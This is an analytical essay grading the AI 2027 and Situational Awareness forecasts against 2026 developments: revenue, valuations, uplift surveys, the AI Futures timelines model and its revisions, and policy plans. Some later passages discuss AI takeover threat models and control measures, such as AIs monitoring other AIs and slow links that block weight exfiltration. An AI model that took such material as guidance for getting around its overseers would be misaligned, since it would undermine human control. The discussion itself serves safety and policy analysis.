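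The forecasts' clearest success is on revenue. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports from Anthropic's filing that the company's annualised revenue grew by $10 billion in October. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, more than the $16.3 billion that WKNO's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026) gives for the first half of the year.

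OpenAI, the leader when the forecasts were written, fell behind. Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its plan for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). In September, Axios had put the figure near $70 billion, citing unnamed sources. The lower figure fits better with OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of about $10 billion, relayed in Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. That revenue implies an average annualized rate of $40 billion for the quarter, and with sales growing 50% a quarter, the rate would have been near $50 billion by the end of September.

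Investors were much less excited than AI 2027 predicted. Its figures imply that they would pay about 45 times annual revenue for the leading company, but they paid about 19 times for Anthropic. Anthropic's valuation includes stock options and other shares that staff have yet to receive, and is about $1.1 trillion without them. OpenAI had hoped to raise money at a valuation of $1.4 trillion and settled for $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). AI 2027 also predicted that OpenBrain's value would pass $1 trillion by early 2026, whereas OpenAI was worth $852 billion in March. Investors would presumably pay more if they believed that one of these companies would automate its own research within a year. They may be wrong, so their caution is weak evidence about the technology, but it is strong evidence against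 AI 2027's account of the mood in late 2026.

The stock market prediction was far too high. The S&P 500 ended 2025 at 6,845.50 points, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Closes Oct. 12 Lower, 2026 Price Return Reaches 14.05%* (2026), so the predicted 30% rise would have taken it to about 8,900. Its highest point of the year, according to finanzen.at's *Optimismus in New York* (2026), was 7,844.52, a gain of less than 15%, and it then fell back. The Nasdaq, which includes many technology companies, lost more than 11% between early October and Anthropic's flotation. The prediction was wrong partly because the story has OpenBrain leading the rise, while the leading real AI companies were private for most or all of the year and couldn't lift the index.

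The time horizon prediction is hard to settle but probably failed. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more in the spring. If its 80% horizon was a fifth of that, as is typical, it was a little over three hours. Reaching three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of December would have taken about five doublings, one every seven or eight weeks. The fastest trend METR has reported is a doubling every 89 days. The real starting point may have been higher, since 16 hours was a minimum.

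The target is also uncertain. The three-week figure comes from the team's April 2025 model. In their newer model, a path that moves at the story's speed reaches a horizon of about a year by the end of 2026, roughly 17 times as long. A three-week horizon at that point would put the story on schedule under the older model but far behind under the newer one.

Two of the other predictions came true earlier than forecast. The defence contract was an "other transaction" agreement, which avoids much of the usual procurement process. AI 2027 had guessed this detail but was "not at all confident" about it.

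In AI 2027, OpenBrain first holds back a model in January 2027, when it decides that Agent-2 is too dangerous to release and too useful for its own research. Anthropic started using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it six weeks later, but gave access only to selected organisations. OpenAI shelved a planned release in September over safety concerns. The companies' reasons were close to those in the story, but the gap between internal and public models was smaller. A reader of the February grading took the scenario to imply that OpenBrain would use its best model in secret for at least four months, and guessed that the real delay was about one month.

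The 2026 results don't show whether takeoff will begin in 2027. The team expected this, writing in February that even by the end of the year it would probably be "difficult to be highly confident" either way.

### Aschenbrenner's claims for 2025 and 2026

*Situational Awareness* makes fewer dated claims, and the firmest are about spending and hardware. Aschenbrenner expected the largest training cluster of around 2026 to cost tens of billions of dollars and draw about a gigawatt, as much as a big nuclear reactor produces. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking listed SpaceX's Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, almost exactly the power he predicted.

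If anything, *Situational Awareness* underestimated investment in AI. It forecast about $500 billion worldwide in 2026, and many readers thought its investment figures unrealistic when it was published. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta alone planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment that year, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. Not all of that is for AI, but even if nearly a third went to other things, the four companies would still match the essay's worldwide forecast.

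His predictions about the returns on this spending are vaguer. He wrote that by 2025 or 2026 AI would bring in more than $100 billion a year for big technology companies, and that there would be companies worth $10 trillion. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were together bringing in about $130 billion a year, so the first claim holds if it refers to the industry as a whole, but not if it refers to either company alone. The second was wrong as of early December, when Apple, the largest company in the S&P 500, was worth around half that.

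He also wrote that by 2025 or 2026 AI would "outpace many college graduates" and beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving. A group of friends read the essay together a year after it came out, and AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), a newsletter account of their reading, judged the first claim true for homework and exams. By then AI systems had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which the reviewer thought few people had expected in June 2024. But Aschenbrenner had meant more than exams. In the autumn of 2025, agents still mostly failed at tasks on the open internet, and the reviewer called this the best argument that the climb from high-schooler to graduate to doctorate "doesn't quite count".

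Aschenbrenner's explanation of progress has held up less well than his figures for spending. He attributed the lull after GPT-4 to the time needed to train a bigger model, and expected the next one to end it. GPT-4.5 was bigger but disappointed its users. The large gains came from models that reason at length before answering, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. The reviewer thought o3 was at least as big a leap as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In Aschenbrenner's terms these gains are mostly unhobbling, the part of his sum that he did not quantify. If the AI 2027 team is right that no training run in 2025 was much larger than GPT-4.5's, the companies were using their vast new clusters for other things, such as serving customers, running experiments and training models to reason.

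If AGI arrived in 2027 entirely through unhobbling, Aschenbrenner's date would be right, but his method would not be vindicated. He got the date by counting orders of magnitude of effective compute, and a forecaster who had counted them correctly would have had no particular reason to expect the gains from reasoning when they came. The method matters more than the date to anyone using Situational Awareness to forecast 2028 or 2030.

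Some predictions in *Situational Awareness* are not yet due. It expected models trained on clusters costing more than $100 billion by 2027 or 2028, and AI agents that could take over a remote worker's job and "widely automate software engineering". One reviewer's gut feeling was that the prediction about agents was wrong, but the reviewer added that they had felt the same about many things that then happened.

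### How much AI speeds up AI research

Whether either forecast works depends on uplift, which is also the number with the weakest evidence. The table lists the main estimates in rough order of date. A figure of 2 means people work twice as fast with AI as without it.

| Who measured it | How | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 tools | Randomised trial on open-source coding | 0.84 |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Survey of staff who used Claude Code most | 1.25 (median) |
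| METR, later tools | A second trial of the same kind | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic, by early 2026 | Survey of technical staff | 2 (median) |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Survey of staff using Claude Mythos Preview | 4 (geometric mean) |
| Ryan Greenblatt, 2026 | Personal estimate for all AI research labour | 1.7 |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Judgement after weighing the others, coding only | 2 |

METR's first trial is the most rigorous and the most surprising. Sixteen experienced developers worked through 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them about a quarter of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them a fifth, so people can be badly wrong about how much the tools help them. The slowdown may not apply to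 researchers at an AI company in late 2026, because the trial tested early-2025 tools on familiar code.

AI 2027 published its estimates before this result came out, and the result is the main reason for the revised starting point. The second trial found a gain, but METR thought its figures were too low. Developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part, since they might have to do some tasks without it. This is a serious problem for the method because, as the tools get better, fewer people will agree to work without them, and those who do will be the people who need them least.

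Anthropic's surveys avoid that problem but depend on what people believe, which can be wrong. The September figure of working 1.25 times as fast is equivalent to saving a fifth of one's time. METR's developers thought they had saved that much when they were in fact slower. In an early 2026 survey, individual answers ranged from 30% to 700%, according to a reader of the grading who cited Anthropic's document on Claude Opus 4.6.

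Kokotajlo argues that the trend may be trustworthy even if the levels are not, because the growth rate is still right if employees exaggerate by the same proportion every time. The reported gain above 1 rose from 0.25 in September to 3 in April, a twelvefold increase in seven months, or a doubling about every two months. Mythos Preview was better than the long-run trend implied for that date, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to three and a half months. He settled on five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

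But the calculation depends heavily on two surveys of different groups, summarised in different ways, and on a starting figure close to 1. If the real speed-up in April was 2 and the September figure was right, the gain only quadrupled, doubling every three and a half months before any correction for Mythos Preview. If there was no speed-up in September, the doubling time can't be calculated.

These figures describe people's work, while the 1.9 that AI 2027 predicted is a progress multiplier. If labour and computing power matter equally, Greenblatt's 1.7 for labour would make progress about 1.3 times as fast, which is the square root of 1.7. Kokotajlo's estimate for coding was 2 in August, and with a doubling every five months it would be 3 by the end of the year. Progress would then be about 1.7 times as fast if coding were a researcher's whole job, and more realistically it would be slower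 than that. So by the lead author's own estimates, uplift will probably end 2026 below the figure in AI 2027, though not hopelessly far below.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to do the rating. The 26% is a share of the work and doesn't measure how much faster research goes. If that share took no time at all and AI gave no help with the rest, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be higher because Claude does help with the rest, or lower because people have to check what it does. At most, the figures show that the division of labour inside one company changed very quickly in six months.

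Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. This is consistent with AI 2027, which doesn't predict a doubling by now. Its multiplier covers only algorithms, so the overall pace doubles only when the multiplier reaches 3, which happens at OpenBrain in January 2027. If Anthropic meant algorithmic progress alone, the finding would still fit the story, but only narrowly, since the story's multiplier is 1.9 at the end of 2026. The finding is stronger evidence against a faster takeoff than against the one in AI 2027.

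OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had built its "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI did its own measurements, and Help Net Security noted that more than half of the agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. Under OpenAI's definition, people choose the problem and state it clearly, which is the part of research that AI 2027 expects to be automated last.

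One early sign suggests this part may come sooner. P-Zero Research has tested models' research taste on tasks with checkable answers, and its preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts, well above Agent-2's level in January 2027 of the story. But Schwarz's doubt about checkable coding tasks applies here too, since choosing what to work on for the next year is among the hardest things in research to check.

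Despite the poor data, the team now gives uplift more weight than METR's time horizons when it forecasts the automation of coding, because it is clearer what level of uplift would count as success. Kokotajlo puts that level at 20 times for coding. A reader of the August post objected that a tool can make engineers many times faster and still achieve nothing without them. On that view, the amount of research that AI agents finish without human intervention would be better evidence.

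## How the authors changed their dates, 2025 to 2026

Kokotajlo and Lifland began pushing back their AGI dates months before they graded their own scenario. By January 2026 each expected AGI two to four years later than he had when the scenario was published, and during 2026 they moved their dates earlier again. Most of the record up to January comes from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which collects their statements back to 2018.

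The milestone being forecast changes from one statement to the next. The team now defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of American remote-work jobs. In December 2025, the automated coder replaced the much faster superhuman coder as the headline milestone. An automated coder only has to be good enough that a company would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

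| Date of statement | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | AGI | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | AGI | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 and January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | 2028 | 2030 |
| July and August 2025 | AGI | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
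| December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | slightly earlier than in April | slightly earlier than in April |
| October 2026 | Superintelligence | about 2029 | – |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence | 2027 | – |

The shifts since 2025 are small compared with earlier ones. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, which the team translates into a median of about 2070. By November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that humanity would pass a "point of no return" by 2030. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, because he assumed that people drawn to AI safety lean towards early dates. He moved it to 2050 after badly underestimating progress on two benchmarks, including MATH.

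Some of his later reasons had less to do with evidence. He thinks he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024 at least partly because he was spending a lot of time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo settled on the end of 2029 in August 2025 after a conversation with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. Forecasters should listen to one another, but this influence makes agreement within the circle weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

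Kokotajlo made most of his change before the new model existed. He moved his date from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, crediting Lifland and Jurkovic's benchmarks-and-gaps argument, though he suspected the argument convinced him because the gains from training on more text had already slowed. Lifland's dates followed the modelling more closely. He moved to 2033 in July 2025, after correcting the old model and seeing METR's finding that AI tools had slowed developers down, and to 2035 in November, based on early results from the new model.

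### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published on 31 December 2025, combined the forecasts of automated coding and takeoff in one calculation. Earlier forecasters had often estimated how much effective compute AGI would need by comparing AI training with the human brain. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, for example, used this method and got a median date of 2050. Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues thought benchmarks had become a better guide by 2025, and used METR's time horizons.

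METR plots horizons against dates. The new model ties them to effective compute instead, so horizons grow more slowly if companies add chips or improve algorithms more slowly. The forecaster guesses what horizon an AI would need to replace a company's coders, then extends the trend to that horizon to find the effective compute required.

Automation starts well before that point. The model treats coding as a large set of tasks of varying difficulty, and the share that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, since a company can't make up for missing tests by writing more of something else. If AI could do half of all coding tasks at no cost, engineers would concentrate on the other half, and under the model's default settings the company would have about 2.8 times as much coding labour. With 90% of the tasks automated,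 the company would have about 32 times as much.

Most of that gain disappears on the way to better AI. Extra coders working side by side get in each other's way, so the model takes roughly the square root, which turns 32 into 5.6. It then combines coding labour (L) with the computing power available for experiments (C), which also has diminishing returns:

experiment output = (a × C^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ ≈ −0.155

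The weight a sets how much computing power matters. Because ρ is slightly negative, computing power and coding labour cannot replace each other indefinitely. If the two have equal weight and the company gets no new chips, automating half of the coding tasks multiplies experiment output by only 1.3, and automating 90% multiplies it by 2.2. The authors estimate that even unlimited coding labour could raise the rate of progress to at most 2 to about 200 times today's rate.

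Research taste comes next. In Lifland's version, a researcher in the top 0.1% picks experiments 3.7 times as valuable as the median researcher's. AI taste improves with effective compute, and AIs replace the researchers whose taste they exceed. The effect is small while AIs replace only the weakest researchers, and much larger once everyone relies on the AI's judgement. When AI taste matches the best human's and coding is also automated, the company has a superhuman AI researcher. The December definition no longer requires it to work 30 times faster and in 30 times the numbers.

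Taste multiplied by experiment output gives research effort, which improves the algorithms. Better algorithms raise effective compute, which automates more coding and improves taste, and so increases research effort again. Each improvement takes more effort than the last, so taste has to grow quickly enough to make up for this. In Lifland's median case it doesn't, because it rises by a quarter of a doubling for each doubling of effective compute and would have to rise by nearly a third. If taste were the only thing improving, each doubling of the research speed-up would take about 20% longer than the one before. In the takeoff model behind AI 2027, each doubling took about 30% less time than the one before.

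This made takeoff slower without ruling out a fast one. Successive doublings get faster in 38% of Lifland's simulations, and 17% of the simulations are at least as aggressive as the old model. The other runs can still reach superintelligence with new chips, but the middle run takes about five years to get there from an automated coder. Lifland expects this to take about two years and Kokotajlo a year and a half, because the model leaves out AIs that design chips, build factories and automate the wider economy. Their correction is sensible, but it makes their takeoff dates depend on a judgement about what the model omits.

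The date of automated coding depends most on three guesses about METR's trend: how fast horizons double now, whether the doublings speed up, and what horizon an automated coder needs. With Kokotajlo's figures, replacing the accelerating curve with a steady exponential moves the date from 2029 to 2034. If that exponential doubles every four months, as horizons had recently done, the date is 2030. Takeoff depends most on a guess about how much research taste AIs gain from each doubling of effective compute.

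### Where the extra years came from

With every parameter at its median, Lifland's old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if horizons grew superexponentially and in September 2028 if they didn't. The new model predicted one in December 2031, roughly three to five years later. The team broke down the five-year gap as follows.

| Change | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
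| Slower growth in the leading company's chips and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting experiment computing power as an input to research | about 1 year |
| New estimates of parameters, mostly for the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |

The largest item arose because the old model ignored diminishing returns to research, a flaw that Lifland corrected in May 2025, and overestimated how much half-capable AIs would help. The bug in the old code explains only about half of that overestimate, and the rest came from a choice that the team now considers too optimistic. The example of a company that automates 90% of its coding but barely doubles its experiments shows why the new figures are so much lower.

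Lifland had already conceded part of the delay when he corrected the old model. Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from AIs doing worse than predicted on METR's 80% time horizons. The authors say that better modelling changed their views more than new evidence did. Someone who trusted the April 2025 dates because of the model therefore had good reason to change their mind, even though the AIs had fallen only slightly short of predictions.

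Neither man adopted the model's result unchanged. Lifland's version gave a median date of late 2030 for an automated coder, which he moved to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the April 2025 model's date and was later glad he had. His 80% interval ran from mid-2027 to 2085, so a two-year shift in the median is small compared with his uncertainty.

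Kokotajlo's intuition was that automated coding would arrive sooner than the model predicted. He could not believe it was more than five years off, given how far AI agents had come in one year, and pointed out that he had written his successful 2021 post almost entirely on intuition. He thought most claims that AI had hit a limit had failed, but he took seriously the claims that models can't keep learning on the job and that they need far more data than people do. He mostly went with the model anyway. He still expected roughly the events of AI 2027, perhaps a year or two late and without one company so far ahead.

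He also wrote that he had private information pointing to somewhat shorter timelines, and that he expected to shorten his dates when he looked again in one to three months, but he left his median unchanged. This is odd, because a forecaster who knows which way his next revision will probably go should make it at once. Otherwise, the published median isn't really the date by which he sees a 50% chance.

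### The headlines of January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the Guardian reported that a leading AI expert had delayed his "timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". The Independent, Inc, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror ran similar stories. In its clarification at the end of the month, AI Futures Project objected that some of the articles implied the authors had been confident that AGI would arrive in 2027, when they never had been.

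Several papers had also compared the old modal year, 2027, with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had been 2028 at publication, so this comparison overstated the delay by a year. The papers also wrongly attributed to Kokotajlo the default dates on the model's website, which used Lifland's later parameters. This was stated on the site, but the team afterwards switched the default to Kokotajlo's parameters.

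The team accepted some of the blame, admitting it hadn't reported its old medians or new mode very prominently. It had also put the modal year in the title. Even in August 2026, when Lifland told Filan that the story showed what the team thought most likely, he added that "we could debate" whether that meant the median or the mode.

The newspapers were still right that the forecasts had moved later. Since April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved about two and a half years later and Lifland's about three and a half. Both men had changed their beliefs, because the new milestone, the automated coder, is easier to reach than the superhuman coder and should come sooner. Lifland's change came largely from repairing and replacing the models, while Kokotajlo had made most of his before the replacement was ready. It would be fair to call this a retreat, though neither had given up on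 AGI arriving by about 2030.

### April and August 2026

The forecasts moved earlier again after about three months. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published on 2 April, moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, although the December post had put Lifland's at mid-2032. The milestone was the same, so the new dates reflect a change in what the two forecasters expected of AI.

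Faster growth in time horizons accounts for much of the year-and-a-half shift. In December, Kokotajlo had thought progress would probably slow within a year or two. He suspected that the boost from scaling up reinforcement learning was about to run out. But horizons kept growing quickly, and by April the authors put the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. A four-month doubling time had brought Kokotajlo's exponential forecast forward by four years, so a smaller change in the doubling time could easily produce a shift of this size.

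By August the authors wanted to rely less on time horizons. Nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and Kokotajlo had worried in December that METR would have more or less given up measuring horizons by 2027. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other ways of estimating when coding will be automated, one based on coding uplift and one on revenue, and gave uplift the most weight.

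The simple version of the uplift method assumes that the gain above 1 grows exponentially:

months to go = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo puts the current uplift at 2 and the uplift from an automated coder at 20, and has the gain, which is the uplift minus 1, doubling every five months. On these figures, the gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028.

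| Change to Kokotajlo's figures | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| An automated coder needs an uplift of 32, the full model's median | 25 | September 2028 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months, the rate from Anthropic's surveys after correction | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift is now 1.2, the top of METR's range from its second trial | 33 | May 2029 |
| Uplift is now 1.04, the bottom of that range | 44 | April 2030 |

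This is more robust than the time-horizon method, in which changing the shape of the curve alone moved Kokotajlo's date by five years. It still assumes that the gain keeps doubling at the same rate, and the evidence for that rate is two staff surveys. Halstead, who gave his own forecast for the first time in August, thought growth might slow if honesty and alignment, rather than technical skill, came to limit what AI agents could do for engineers. The model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He lowered these to 60% and 80%.

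For the revenue method, the authors assume that the leading AI company's annualised revenue grows exponentially with its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, which is about a year's progress. They expect this growth to slow, so they use five to seven times a year. They then guess what revenue a company would have when it first automated its coding.

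All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is some evidence, because uplift, revenue and time horizons are different measurements. But the same people chose the thresholds, and all three methods use the same model, with the same assumptions about chips and staff. The authors concede that they may have been "subconsciously biased" towards confirming their existing views, and Lifland had looked at the simple model's results before he set his uplift figures.

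The August post moved the forecast dates only slightly earlier. It also lowered the probability of very fast takeoffs, because the model now accounts for the time a company needs to train a new AI before benefiting from better algorithms. Kokotajlo moved his median one month earlier to account for the pace at which events were following AI 2027.

The authors also decided that their dates would assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Their supplementary material had implied that they allowed for such slowdowns, but they hadn't thought much about it, and some of them had assumed no slowdowns. Earlier medians are therefore not strictly comparable with later ones, and none of the August dates is a forecast of what will actually happen. For example, if a forecaster gives an automated coder a 50% chance of arriving by mid-2028 at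 full speed, and a 30% chance that a deliberate slowdown would delay it beyond that date, the overall chance is 35%.

A reader commented on the forum copy of the post that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was now less than two and a half years away, which puts it before early 2029, and that he and Lifland were no closer to agreeing. Lifland replied that the ratio of their remaining times exaggerates the difference, since they would make nearly the same plans if one expected AGI in a day and the other in ten. But he accepted that the gap in years had hardly narrowed and called the situation "somewhat concerning". The situation is concerning because the two men have shared an office, a model and most of their evidence for over two years, and still disagree about what the evidence implies.

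### November 2026

In October, the Turkish newspaper Sözcü reported in *Her şeyini riske atıp uyardı* that Kokotajlo had given about a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2029 in an interview. A month later he expected it sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi describes how METR's report from inside Anthropic led many forecasters to reconsider their timelines. The AI Futures Project published another update, and Zvi contrasts its forecast with his own view that a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is less than 50% likely, "but not so far under 50%", which implies that the project put the chance at 50% or more.

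Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been one of the best-known advocates of a slow takeoff, changed his view more than most. In November he argued that AI was on course for very rapid progress very soon, with AIs possibly taking over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

Zvi thought the shift was in the right direction but worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline. He also complained that people were reacting to what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their internal pace. That complaint applies to the AI Futures Project too. If the companies' internal pace was public knowledge by the summer, the August update, which hardly changed the forecast dates, was too cautious. Alternatively, outsiders may have been right to discount the companies' claims until METR had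 examined them.

On 27 November, Patel (2026) brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20%. By Patel's account, Kokotajlo also expects superintelligence in 2027, as in the story. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. In 2025 he had given 2045 or later for an AI that could merely replace a remote worker, so he has moved earlier too, though by less. Both thought having a plan for either case mattered more than the difference between 20% and 50%.

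Press coverage also reversed. Ten months after the Guardian reported a delay, experts said in *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026), an article for the defence news site Defense One, that superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Kokotajlo's median date had moved from 2027 to about the end of 2030 and most or all of the way back in less than two years. These shifts are a better guide than his stated intervals to how much any one of his medians can be trusted, including the latest.

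### Aschenbrenner

Aschenbrenner never gave a median date for AGI that he could later revise. Since publishing his essays he has been known mainly as an investor, and he seems not to have published a series of updates like Kokotajlo's and Lifland's that would show whether he still thinks AGI by 2027 is plausible.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's fund is poor evidence of what he now believes. Someone who expects AGI in 2027 would want to own companies that supply chips and power, but so would someone who expects a decade of heavy spending on AI that doesn't produce AGI. The fund's forced sales don't show a change of mind either, because an investor whose lender demands repayment has to sell regardless of his views.

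## Policies proposed on the strength of the scenarios

Aschenbrenner wanted his forecast to change US government policy. He complained that the leading AI companies were handing China the key secrets of AGI, and he wanted them to protect their laboratories against foreign spies. He also wanted giant computing clusters built in America, which would require raising the country's electricity output by tens of percent.

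His third proposal was a government AGI project, which he expected to exist in some form by 2027 or 2028 because he thought no start-up could handle superintelligence. In his view the government need not nationalise the companies, which might work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. He thought the project would preserve America's lead over China and so make a settlement possible. Once the United States and its allies were clearly going to win, they could offer Beijing a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

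In November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI. The timing doesn't show that he persuaded anyone on the commission. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) also argues for a government project, mostly because of lead times. Secure data centres take years to build and chips can't be redesigned quickly, so a government that waits until superintelligence is close will have to use insecure ones. It also proposes tying the project to counterintelligence operations that disrupt similar projects in rival countries.

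American companies have built most of the clusters in the United States without a government project. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a foreign-policy research organisation, calls the American lead in clusters fragile because limited grid capacity, permits and local opposition are holding back construction while the Gulf states offer developers energy and capital.

The main case against the government project came from Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), accepts that superintelligence could let one country dominate the rest, and concludes that the rest would therefore not let any country finish building it. Rivals could sabotage the project fairly easily, by hacking it or, at the extreme, by bombing its data centres.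 The paper calls this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear deterrence.

The objection is a good one, because a gigawatt cluster is hard to hide and can't be moved. But it is weaker if the decisive stage takes only months, as Aschenbrenner expected, because a rival would have to recognise what was happening, agree on a response and carry it out in that time.

### What the AI 2027 team asked for, and who read it

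The AI Futures Project attached no recommendations to AI 2027, but its members proposed smaller measures that didn't depend on the scenario coming true. In a podcast interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo wanted whistleblower protection, tracking of AI chips, more AI expertise in government, and a limit on the share of computing power that companies put into research. His example was 80% for serving customers and 20% for research. The team also wanted a smaller gap between the models that companies use internally and those the public can use. According to tportal's *Autor zlokobnog scenarija 'AI 2027' sada ima plan za 'spas čovječanstva'*, Kokotajlo expected the companies to dislike this.

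AI 2027 had an unusually large readership for a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox say millions read it. Its best-known political reader is Vice President JD Vance, who said in 2025 that he had read it and was seriously worried, according to tportal. He did not link any US government decision to the scenario. Lifland told Filan that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations, but that the rival scenarios people sent in were less exciting than the team had hoped.

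Kokotajlo expects an American president to panic about AI at some point, and he wants readers to be discussing a better plan before that happens.

### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project published its plan, *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead, Lifland, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, on 9 July 2026. It is another dated story, in which the United States and China agree to avoid a race and superintelligence arrives ten years later than it otherwise would have. *AI 2040* recommends the story's central decision without predicting it, but does predict what would follow from that decision.

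| Year in the plan | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal |
| 2030 | Superintelligence would have arrived without it |
| Early 2030s | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI ability at the same rate |
| 2032–33 | The economy grows by about 85% |
| Mid-2030s | They pause at AIs about as able as the best human experts |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans still have jobs |
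| 2040 | People give AIs they judge fully aligned control over matters such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence follows |

Kokotajlo summed up the plan for Rodriguez and Cox in four principles. The two countries buy time by forbidding a runaway intelligence explosion. Companies publish everything about how they train AIs, except the weights and their customers' conversations. Because the training methods are public, firms in many countries catch up with the leaders, so no single company or president controls the best AIs. Finally, the countries keep the arrangement reversible, so that if it fails, nobody starts the next race with far more computing power than in 2029.

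Under the proposal in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments wouldn't need to trust each other, because each could check what the other does with its chips. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could follow each new chip to a licensed customer. Governments would trace older chips by checking sales records and looking for the sites that use enough power to house them. The team estimates that these methods could find 98.5% of the older chips. The chips would then go to data centres that the other country's inspectors may visit, where monitoring devices would show what the chips are doing.

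Rodriguez and Cox report that the monitoring hardware would initially cost single-digit billions of dollars and add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre. The schedule is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Alexander says the devices would take one or two years to get ready, but Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the team's own assessment lists core work on inspection and monitoring as not started or behind schedule.

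The plan calls for a pause of about a decade rather than an indefinite one, and Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for the limit. Treaties lapse, as the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia did in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Chips also improve, so a laboratory could eventually train a dangerous AI on equipment too small to find. Finally, a government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might reach its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than ten years.

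During the pause, people use AIs as capable as the best human experts to work on alignment. They rely more on guarding the AIs than on trusting them. The AIs run in data centres whose connections are so slow that copying the weights out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Kokotajlo thinks a billion such AIs, working at 100 times human speed, could plausibly solve alignment in a few years. But he puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if governments adopt the plan, and as things stand he doesn't expect alignment to be solved in time.

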